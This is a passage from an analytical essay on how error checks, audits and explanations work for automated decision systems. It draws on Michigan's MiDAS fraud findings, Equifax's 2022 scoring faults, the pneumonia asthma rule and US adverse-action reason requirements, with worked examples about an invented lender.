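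Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. According to the complaint, as summarised by the same court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the software averaged a claimant's earnings over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. The formula assigns them $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so their eight reports of no income look false. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency charged her $4,706 for that period and a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the formula but doesn't prove that the finding was false.

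Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the widely repeated figure that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, after the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases flagged as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 reviewed cases were not fraudulent. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's results for a larger group of 62,784 cases from the same period, none of which the claimants had appealed.

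| Cases reviewed | Number | Share of findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Completed review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, flagged by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 70% of the findings in the completed review. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That figure seems too high, or at least unproven, because in May 2017 the agency used the same number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose findings it upheld.

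A reversal also doesn't always mean that the flag was baseless. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the claimant had not earned the reported wages during the weeks in question. This second problem was more prominent in an earlier batch of cases that involved staff, where averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Some of the people cleared this way may have been overpaid.

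### What human review Michigan had

Staff could open cases and issue findings, but the court notes that they applied the same decision rules as the software. Staff who must record fraud when a questionnaire isn't returned add very little. This probably helps explain why the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in cases referred to an investigator. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. Their reversal rate was lower than that of cases the computer decided alone, which suggests that involving people helped, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

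CSG, a consulting company the agency had hired, suggested a better process, in which the software would recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, though apparently not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. An examiner working under those conditions would have good reason to accept the software's flags.

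Claimants could also appeal after a finding. The federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, available on FindLaw, lists several stages of appeal, from a new determination by the agency to a hearing before an administrative law judge and eventually the state courts. The court found that the four remaining plaintiffs lost no money until months or years after the notices. It held that two agency supervisors were immune because no clearly established law forbade these procedures, and it did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

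Appeals were slow. According to state Auditor General figures reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and judges upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the 8% figure can't be generalized to all findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit concluded the agency needed to do better at telling people why it accused them.

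Even a timely appeal did not stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September, after reviewing the information he had submitted, it declared its findings void. It then returned the money. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement of the Bauserman class action, which included about 3,000 people, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

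Michigan's check was partly to blame, because averaging wages created false discrepancies. An average could not show what happened in a particular week, however carefully someone read it. But the larger failure was to act on the flags. About 30% of the findings survived the completed review, a higher share than the 20% of flags that are correct in the invented lender's first example. A 30% success rate can be good for choosing which files to review, but it is terrible for deciding whom to punish. These figures are not enough to calculate MiDAS's detection rate or false alarm rate, because they include neither the fraud it missed nor the honest claims it did not flag.

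Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law addresses the larger failure, as long as the people who now decide can depart from the software's rules. The complaint alleged that after August 2015, staff used no more discretion than MiDAS had.

### Who gets flagged

A formula that averages wages over a quarter can be wrong only about people whose earnings varied during that quarter, such as seasonal workers and people between jobs. False alarms from range and contribution checks can also fall mostly on certain groups.

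Suppose a 45-year-old engineer has recently moved to the United States and has a good salary and a four-month-old credit file. Her age and the length of her file are each within the limits, since students have short files too, but few people in the training data are her age with so short a file, so a nearest-neighbour check may flag her. If her contributions on the scorecard are −30 for account age, +5 each for card utilisation and late payments, and 0 for the rest, her dominance share is 75%, and the contribution check flags her as well, even though she scores 640 and gets the loan. Account age dominates because a person with an almost empty file has little else to contribute to the score.

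The overall false alarm rate can hide differences between groups. If a tenth of sound applicants have short files, and the check flags 23% of them and 3% of the others, the overall rate is still 5%. In the lender's first example, people with short files would receive 2,254 of the 4,900 benign flags.

These percentages are invented, but Wu and colleagues' results for ordinary rows from new sources show an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect varies. The range checks that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested would not have flagged patients from unfamiliar ethnic groups much more often than other patients.

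The evidence is more direct for checks based on a model's uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines selective abstention, in which the software withholds its prediction when uncertainty is high and a person decides without it. Citing earlier studies, it notes that models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing gaps. One of those studies, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), found that letting a model abstain can increase differences in accuracy between groups, and warned developers to use the technique with care.

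It may seem odd that withholding doubtful predictions could harm the group with the most doubtful ones. The harm arises when uncertainty is a worse guide to errors in that group. Suppose a model makes these decisions:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 400 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| Withheld | 1,000, including 300 wrong | 200, including 20 wrong |
| Error rate among the rest | 1.1% | 7.5% |

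The small group has twice the share of its cases withheld, yet its remaining decisions hardly improve. The gap in error rates between the groups grows from 4 percentage points to 6.4. If only 10 of the 200 withheld decisions had been wrong, the small group's error rate would have risen to 8.75%. Whether its members end up worse off also depends on whether the people who decide the withheld cases are more accurate than the model.

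Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make flagging more equal. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proves that if a system raises an alert when a person matches enough suspicious attributes, groups with different exposure to chance matches will have different false alarm rates under any common threshold. A small difference in exposure can become a large difference in alerts. For example, suppose matches follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, and innocent people average two matches in one group and three in the other.

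| Matches needed for an alert | Group averaging two | Group averaging three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 8.4% | 5 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 1.2% | 11 |

The higher threshold spares most of the innocent people in both groups who would be flagged at the lower one, but it doubles the ratio between the two groups' false alarm rates. Which effect matters more is a matter of judgement. The second group would surely prefer the higher threshold, since its false alarm rate falls by six-sevenths.

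*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* concludes that only equal exposure can remove the disparity. That is too strong for checks in general, because a lender could set a separate threshold for each group. But treating people differently by group may be unlawful where the group is defined by ethnicity or national origin. A lender could more safely compare applicants who have short files with each other. This would remove many harmless flags, but it could also let some errors through, since a file would look ordinary even if it were short because the credit bureau had lost half of it. Whichever method it uses, the lender should count harmless flags and waiting times separately for each group.

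### When a quick look is enough

Defenders of checks can reply that a benign flag does little harm if it only leads to a quick look. The invented lender's first example supports this. At ten minutes each, reviewing 6,100 flags takes about 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one person's working time, and finds 1,200 wrong decisions.

The reply works only if the reviewer can settle the case from what is already on the screen. A reviewer who finds a payslip in applicant B's file can release the loan within minutes. If the payslip is missing and takes three days to arrive, the reviewer still spends only ten minutes, but 4,900 sound applicants like B wait a combined 14,700 days. In Michigan, the missing evidence was often a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency said employers were reluctant to supply, so a quick look could not have settled those cases.

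What happens during the wait matters as much as its length. A hospital can give a patient the usual treatment while a doctor checks an odd result, and a benefits agency can keep paying. The delay then does the person very little harm. Michigan's agency did the opposite when it treated people who didn't reply as guilty and collected money while an appeal was open. A lender can't easily pay out a loan first and check it later, so its flags always do some harm to people whose applications were sound.

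Frequent false alarms also make it harder for reviewers to keep giving each flag a real look, even a quick one. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to ignore some reminders, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they made. But repeats seem sensible to remove first. A lender could record that it has already verified B's income and not flag it again on the next application.

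Reviewers who see 42 sound decisions for every wrong one may also become less careful, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did. If they recognise only half the errors they review, a check that flags 60% of wrong decisions leads to only 30% being corrected. The lender can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by mixing a few files with known errors into the review queue without telling them which ones they are.

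## Which errors raise no flag, and how can they be found?

In the first example, the check flags 1,200 of the invented lender's 2,000 wrong decisions that year and passes the other 800, along with 93,100 sound decisions. Nothing the check measures distinguishes those 800 from the sound decisions, so the lender needs another way to find them, and which way works depends on what went wrong.

### Four causes

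An error gets past both checks if the case still resembles earlier ones.

A false input can be plausible, like the stranger's missed payment in applicant C's file. Many people have missed a payment, so the value is in range. Many of them also have fairly high card utilisation and several inquiries, so the combination is familiar. The scorecard deducts the usual points, which makes the contribution ordinary too. Catching the error requires knowing whose payment it was, and the file doesn't contain that information.

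The model may also have learned a wrong pattern from its training data. The people affected were in that data, so new people like them are in range. The model gives the characteristic they share the same mistaken contribution every time, so the contribution check compares new decisions with past ones that contain the same mistake.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change after training. For example, layoffs can make applicants default more often than earlier applicants with the same files. Neither the files nor the scorecard has changed, so the contributions are the same and these applicants still pass both checks.

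Finally, the target can be biased, meaning that the outcome the model learns to predict differs systematically from the one that matters. Suppose a lender counts a loan as bad once a payment is 90 days late, and only staff in the northern branch call late payers on day 80. Fewer northern loans will count as bad, even if borrowers at both branches are equally able to repay, so a model trained on these records deducts points from southern applicants. The training data include thousands of southern applicants, and each loses the same number of points, so neither check raises a flag. Later outcomes will also agree with the model as long as the northern staff keep calling.

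### A frozen date at Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, calculates credit scores from its files and sells them to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculates these scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, later investigated, and Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax had put "test code" into live use, and some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring models worked correctly, but the fault gave them wrong values for attributes, the figures they take as inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. An anonymous industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) said the affected attributes also included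 the number of inquiries within a month and the age of the oldest account.

In August 2022, Equifax (2022) said it had fixed the fault on 6 April, but the CFPB gives 8 April. According to Manins (2026), Equifax now also gives 8 April. Counts of the people affected range from 139,000 to about 4 million because they measure different things.

| What the figure counts | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
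| Any wrong score or attribute sent to a third party | About 4 million | Lawyers for the consumers, in Manins |
| Scores at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 | CFPB |
| Scores that moved by 25 points or more, presumably in either direction | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |
| Scores at least 25 points too low | 139,000 | CFPB |

Equifax said that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms. Both statements can be true, since a lender can approve a loan and still charge more for it.

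It is unclear how Equifax discovered the fault. Three members of Congress asked the company in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2022). In its statement that August, Equifax said only that it had "identified" a coding issue, and the CFPB's order doesn't cover the discovery. New York's Attorney General, who reached a separate settlement, dated the discovery to March 2022, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. If that is right, the fault continued for at least six days after Equifax knew about it, though the announcement may have confused the discovery with the start of the fault. Equifax reportedly began telling lenders in May. The New York settlement requires the company to review its customers' error reports at least weekly, which could help find such faults sooner.

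A lender's own checks could not have caught most of these errors, because a 655 that should have been a 680 is still an ordinary score. A check on the whole population's scores alone would probably have missed the fault too. The members of Congress cited a Wall Street Journal report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points. Even if every change had been downward, the bank's average score would have fallen by only 1.4 points. With a standard deviation of 80 points, that shift gives a population stability index of about 0.0003. To reach 0.1, the level at which lenders usually start to worry, every score would have had to fall by about 25 points.

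Equifax had far more data than any one lender. With a million scores from before the change and a million from after it, a 1.4-point fall in the average would be statistically unmistakable. But the average can also move that much for harmless reasons, such as more people applying for mortgages in spring.

Monitoring each attribute would have been more likely to catch the error. Suppose 40% of applicants normally have an inquiry within the past month, and the frozen date cut this to 25%. The index for that attribute would be 0.10, even if the index for scores hardly moved. Without figures for the attributes, outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed that much.

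A simpler test would almost certainly have worked. Equifax could have recalculated a few files each day with an independent copy of the software. Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, passed on Equifax's estimate that the fault may have affected about 12% of scores. At that rate, a random sample of 50 files would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one discrepancy. The test has to continue after the new code goes live, because code with a frozen date gives the right answer on that date and may only go wrong later. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes how Equifax eventually compared the faulty scores with scores simulated after the fix, but it did this to measure the damage, once it knew about the fault.

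Explanations would have helped little. A refused applicant whose notice mentioned recent inquiries might have ordered a credit report to check them. By Equifax's account, the reports were correct, because the fault affected only what the company calculated from them. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement to compensate the people affected, and set the final hearing for 22 January 2027. Equifax denies liability.

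### Debts that appeared twice

The CFPB's 2025 order also describes a fault that was easier for the people affected to see. In March 2022, another coding error at Equifax duplicated collection records (entries for unpaid debts that have gone to a debt collector) in 46,400 files. People had already disputed these records. Two collection records in a file are not unusual, so a lender's checks would probably pass a file that listed one debt twice.

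Equifax corrected the code on 12 April 2022 but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. In the process, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since at least January 2020. The oldest had apparently gone unnoticed for more than two years. ConsumerAffairs reports that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.2 million to settle claims over duplicate collection reports.

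Anyone who read their own credit report could have spotted the second entry, but getting it removed was harder. The CFPB found that Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month and, in the vast majority, accepted the data supplier's answer without review. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous. So the false entry may stay in the file even when an explanation leads someone like C to it.

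### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned readable rules, including the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

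The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients' death rate low. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one of the researchers recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule, and they said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the rule probably did reflect the data.

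Neither check would have flagged these patients. Asthma was one of the recorded inputs, and enough patients had it for several kinds of model to learn the pattern, so a new asthmatic patient was an ordinary input. The model would have lowered the predicted risk for earlier asthmatic patients as well, so asthma's contribution was also ordinary. An accuracy test would have missed the error too, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care.

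The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar rules remained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

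Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs, plus terms for ten pairs of inputs. A doctor can view every part as a graph. On records of 14,199 patients, the model was slightly more accurate than a random forest (0.858 against 0.846), so readability did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause for these two but had not confirmed it.

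The graph for heart rate revealed a problem in the data. The data gave a rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was unmeasured or assumed to be normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A nearest-neighbour check would therefore treat 0 as typical and might flag a healthy 75.

The readable model was useful only because its readers knew that asthma is dangerous. They could also have found the pattern in an opaque model by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for some patients and watching the predicted risk fall. This is a simple form of explanation and is easy to repeat for 46 inputs, but it becomes laborious when a pattern involves a combination of inputs, because 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs.

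Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on how people use it. Caruana (2022) notes that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. The asthma case therefore involves a biased target as well as a wrong pattern.

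### Estimating what the checks miss

The lender can estimate how many errors its checks miss without explaining any decisions. It can do this most directly by drawing a random sample of unflagged decisions and comparing them with evidence from outside the file, such as payslips and other lenders' own records. Of the 93,900 unflagged decisions, 800 (0.85%) are wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain about four errors.

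This gives only a rough estimate. If the auditors find four errors, the 95% confidence interval for all unflagged decisions runs from about 200 errors to 1,900. Since the check caught 1,200, its detection rate could be between 39% and 85%. A sample of 5,000 with 43 errors would narrow that range to between 52% and 67%, but at an hour per file, the larger audit would take two or three people a year.

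Suppose the sample of 500 contains no errors. If a share p of unflagged decisions is wrong, the probability of such a sample is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.6%, or about 560 errors. The true number in this example is 800, so the bound would be wrong, but the lender would draw a clean sample only about once in 70 attempts.

The lender should also sample refusals separately. If a fifth of the unflagged decisions are refusals, a general sample of 500 contains only about 100 of them, and finding no errors in those 100 leaves an upper bound of 3% on their error rate. Auditors can also miss errors. If they catch only half of the errors planted in their files as a test, and they find four real errors, the sample probably contained about eight.

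Planted faults can test both the checks and the auditors. In a copy of its system, the lender could freeze the date, swap two labels, or add a false pattern to the training data and retrain the model. This shows which of these faults the checks catch, but the overall detection rate also depends on how common each fault is. Suppose the checks catch 90% of incomes with an extra zero and 2% of late payments recorded against the wrong person. If these are the only errors, the detection rate is 11% when a tenth of them are extra zeros and 46% when half are. A random audit can help estimate how common each fault is, and it can also find faults that nobody thought to plant.

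An audit of documents finds nothing wrong if every file is accurate but the model is out of date. To detect that problem, the lender has to compare the model's predictions with later outcomes. Suppose the model predicted a 4% default rate for 2,000 unflagged loans. The lender should expect about 80 defaults, and the number would usually fall between 63 and 97 if borrowers default independently. If 120 default, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. By the time the lender knows this, it may have made another 100,000 decisions. Missed early payments can give some warning.

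This comparison leaves out everyone the lender refused, because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid. It can look at how refused applicants handled loans from other companies, but those who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't. A better method is to approve a small random share of the applicants just below the cut-off. If the scorecard predicts that 75 of 500 such borrowers will default and only 40 do, it overestimates the risk near the cut-off. The lender will lose money on some of these loans. It can't reasonably extend the experiment to people it expects to default, since a failed loan would harm them too. The pneumonia researchers had the same problem, because their records could not show what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, and nobody could ethically withhold it to find out.

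### What explanations and audits can each find

The table compares methods for finding errors that pass both checks. Software faults have their own row because the file can be accurate while the attributes calculated from it are wrong, as happened at Equifax.

| Cause | Explanation | Audit of files and calculations | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False but plausible input | Can reveal it if the person affected sees it and knows the truth | Finds it, given independent evidence | Rarely reveal it |
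| Software fault | Unlikely to reveal it | Finds it by recalculation | Reveal it only if the effect is large |
| Wrong pattern | Can reveal it before the model is in use, if a reader recognises it | Finds nothing, because the files are true | May reveal it once bad decisions have done harm |
| Changed relation | Doesn't reveal it | Finds nothing | Reveal it, but late |
| Biased target | May raise suspicion | Finds nothing | Agree with the model |

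Explanations have their clearest advantage in finding wrong patterns like the asthma rule, because people could die while we wait for outcomes. Audits are the better check when an error favours the applicant. For example, if a clerk types an income of 52,000 instead of 25,000 and the applicant gets the loan, the error will probably remain until someone compares the file with a payslip.

Some errors escape both audits and explanations. A forged payslip can mislead an auditor as easily as it misled the lender, and an explanation would repeat the false income. A biased target can also go unnoticed if nobody questions how the lender defines a bad loan. In the branch example, a reader might wonder why southern applicants lose points, but would have to know about the telephone calls to see that the records were unfair.

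The hardest errors to identify are refusals of people who would have repaid. If a lender refuses everyone with a 20% risk of default, and its estimates are accurate, four in five of them would have repaid. Their files are correct and the scorecard works as intended, so an audit finds no fault and an explanation of the refusal is accurate. Lending to a few of them at random would confirm the proportion, but the lender still couldn't tell which of the others would have repaid.

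## Can the checks supply the reasons owed to a refused applicant?

US lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, including people they were right to refuse. The invented lender refused A and C, but neither check flagged either applicant, so flags can't supply the reasons a notice needs. The arithmetic behind the contribution check comes much closer to supplying them, because lenders have used nearly the same arithmetic for decades to choose the reasons they give.

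### What the lender has to tell A

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending, and added a right to reasons in 1976. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history showing that lawmakers wanted applicants to learn the specific problem, such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt, and not only that they had failed to meet a creditor's standards. A Senate committee also expected that requiring reasons would discourage discrimination and allow people refused because of wrong information to correct it.

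Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. In a letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that represents low-income consumers, explains that a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. "Our system flagged your application as unusual" would surely fail too, because it identifies nothing about the applicant.

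The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So the law requires more than a flag but less than a full explanation. A's notice could consist of three phrases and not mention how many points were missing.

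The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second set of disclosures when a lender relies on a credit report or a credit score. A rule notice republished by the law firm Severson & Werson (2011) lists most of them.

| | ECOA | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the lender's decision | Yes | No |
| Factors behind the credit score | Only if they were also reasons for the decision | Up to four, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them |
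| The score, its date and the range of possible scores | No | Yes |
| Where the data came from | No | The credit bureau's name, with a right to a free report and to dispute errors |

The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the lender's reasons for refusing a loan. A bureau might give someone a low score mainly because of late payments, while the lender refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the amount requested. The official commentary states that listing the score's key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

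C needs both disclosures. ECOA gives C the phrase "late payments", and the FCRA gives C the name of the bureau whose file contains the stranger's missed payment. However, the FCRA requirement is weakly enforced. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the Federal Reserve listed missing or defective FCRA notices among the most common consumer compliance violations of 2022 at the banks it examines, and many courts have held that consumers can't sue over them.

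### When a flag causes the refusal

The lender could refuse applicants based on a check, for instance by automatically rejecting everyone whose income is outside the range in the training data. The commentary says that a lender who refuses someone because of an automatic rule must disclose the specific factor, so B would get a notice that mentions income. But the lender needn't say how the factor counted, so the notice could consist of the single word "income". B, who earns more than anyone in the training data, would almost certainly conclude that their income was too low.

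If a flag only leads to a review, any reasons for refusal come from the review. Suppose a loan officer asks D for a payslip, D never sends one, and the officer refuses the loan. D had passed the scorecard with 680 points, so under the commentary the reasons must relate to what the officer considered. "Unable to verify income", one of the phrases on the official sample form, would be accurate and useful, because D would know which document to find.

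In some situations, US law allows a refusal based on a flag alone. The 2008 edition of the Federal Reserve's commentary says that declining a card purchase in a shop is not adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, such as a burst of spending in a short time, so the card company owes no statement of reasons. This seems sensible where the cardholder can ring the bank and resolve the problem within minutes.

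It works much less well when the bank freezes the whole account. The National Consumer Law Center describes people who lose access to their money after a fraud alert and can't find out why. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for wrongly freezing or closing accounts between 2011 and 2016. Those decisions relied largely on automated fraud detection. Many banks think they must stay silent, because a customer who hears the reason could guess that the bank has reported them to the authorities. The Center replies that the law forbids banks from disclosing the report, but not from describing the activity that caused concern.

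The letter also cites a bank lobby group's survey in which a sample of large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports. Law enforcement responded to a median of 4% of the reports. Investigators may use a report without replying to the bank, so the response rate doesn't support the conclusion, quoted in the letter, that 90–95% of the people reported were likely innocent. But only about one alert in 25 even led to a report, so a customer whose account is frozen on an alert alone has good reason to want to know what caused the alert.

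### Two methods from the age of scorecards

A loan officer who refuses someone usually has a reason in mind, but a scorecard adds up points on every line, so the lender needs a rule for deciding which lines were the reasons. The Federal Reserve addressed this question in a 1982 interpretation of Regulation B, which it administered until the CFPB took over in 2011. The Federal Reserve later replaced its separate interpretations with a single commentary, which absorbed some of them and superseded the rest.

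The current commentary still accepts two methods, which compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. In both named methods, the lender subtracts the reference group's average points from the applicant's on each line, then names the lines with the largest shortfalls.

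The contributions in the example already use the first reference group. For the second, suppose applicants just above the cut-off have average contributions of −25, −2, −8, −2 and −3 on the five lines, relative to all applicants. These add up to −40, so the group's average score is 620.

| | Card utilisation | Recent inquiries | Late payments | Account age | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
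| A against all applicants | −35 | −20 | −10 | +5 | +10 | −50 |
| Applicants just above the cut-off | −25 | −2 | −8 | −2 | −3 | −40 |
| A against applicants just above the cut-off | −10 | −18 | −2 | +7 | +13 | −10 |
| C against all applicants | −15 | −10 | −25 | 0 | +5 | −45 |
| C against applicants just above the cut-off | +10 | −8 | −17 | +2 | +8 | −5 |

The first reason listed for A's refusal depends on the comparison group. It is high card utilisation when A is compared with all applicants, but recent inquiries when A is compared with those who barely passed. Most of those who barely passed also have high utilisation, so it does less to distinguish A from them. Both lists of reasons are lawful, but the first suggests that A should pay down the cards and the second that A should wait.

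The order doesn't always change. With the averages first given for this group (−15, −10, −10, −5 and 0), A's differences would be −20, −10, 0, +10 and +10, and utilisation would come first under both methods. A lender can't know whether the order will change until it calculates its own averages.

The second method seems better suited to a refused applicant because its differences add up to the number of points the applicant fell short by, 10 for A and 5 for C. It also removes card utilisation from C's reasons, since C does better on it than applicants who barely pass. Fortunately, both methods put late payments, where the error is, at the top of C's list.

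A contribution check uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. For the notice, the lender only has to rank the negative contributions, however common they are. If card utilisation is the main reason for half of all refusals, its contribution can be ordinary and still belong at the top of A's notice. Measured against applicants just above the cut-off, A's dominance share is 18/50, or 36%, and C's is 17/45, or 38%, so the contribution check would pass both under this method too.

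Choosing reasons by how unusual they are could put the wrong reason first. Suppose A lost 35 points on card utilisation and 10 on late payments. If 15% of applicants lose at least 35 points on card utilisation, but only 2% lose at least 10 on late payments, then A's late payments are the more unusual contribution. The lender would name them first, even though A lost more than three times as many points on card utilisation.

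The commentary does include something similar to a range check, but for another purpose. Lenders that want to use age in a scoring system must revalidate the system periodically, and the Federal Reserve's 2008 edition suggests comparing default rates across score bands or analysing population stability. The lender does this for its own use, and it doesn't reduce what the lender owes A.

### Reasons from a machine-learning model

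For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, a typical system produces the reasons in four steps, often using Shapley values for the first:

1. It calculates how much each input raised or lowered this applicant's score, compared with a reference group.
2. It adds together the contributions of related inputs, such as all those that measure card balances.
3. It sorts the groups that lowered the score and keeps the largest, usually no more than four.
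4. It prints the phrase that the lender has assigned to each group.

The second step, combining related inputs, can change which reason comes first. Suppose utilisation on the newest card contributes −8, utilisation across all cards −7, months spent near the limit −6, and recent inquiries −12. Inquiries rank first when each input is ranked separately, but utilisation ranks first, at −21, once the lender combines the three card inputs. Combining them is probably more helpful, since an applicant thinks of card debt as one problem, though the model doesn't determine how to group the inputs.

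The legal standard does help a lender choose between versions of the Shapley value. One version gives part of the credit to unused inputs that are correlated with the inputs the model uses. If the model used only income, a lender relying on this version could list a low card limit as a reason for refusal. This would probably break the rule that reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored.

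Even exact Shapley values can mislead an applicant. The earlier model deducts 10 points for many inquiries alone, 10 for high utilisation alone and 60 for both together. Fixing either one therefore recovers 50 of the 60 points. But each gets a Shapley value of −30, so the notice lists both, and the applicant may think that both need fixing. A counterfactual would show the effect of fixing only one, which a list of principal reasons does not.

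Explanation methods also give conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four data sets, including one of German credit records. The methods often differed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had run into such differences at work. The problem may be somewhat smaller in lending, because four of the six methods need a model's gradients, which the tree-based models popular with lenders do not have. A lender with a tree-based model can calculate Shapley values exactly, but it still has to choose the reference group, the version and the grouping.

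Agreement between methods wouldn't prove that the reasons were accurate, since the methods could all be wrong in the same way. A more direct test is to replace the inputs behind a stated reason with the reference group's values and run the model again. The score should improve more than it does when the lender replaces inputs it didn't name. If it often improves less, the lender is giving applicants the wrong reasons.

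Hudson Cook, a law firm, reports in its review of 2025 that CFPB examiners looked at some car lenders whose credit models used very large numbers of inputs. These lenders had not validated that their way of selecting reasons produced accurate results. Other firms may now find it harder to learn from such cases. Ncontracts, which sells compliance software, reports that from May 2026 the CFPB removed thousands of pages from its website, including all 35 editions of the reports describing its examiners' findings.

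### The withdrawn circulars

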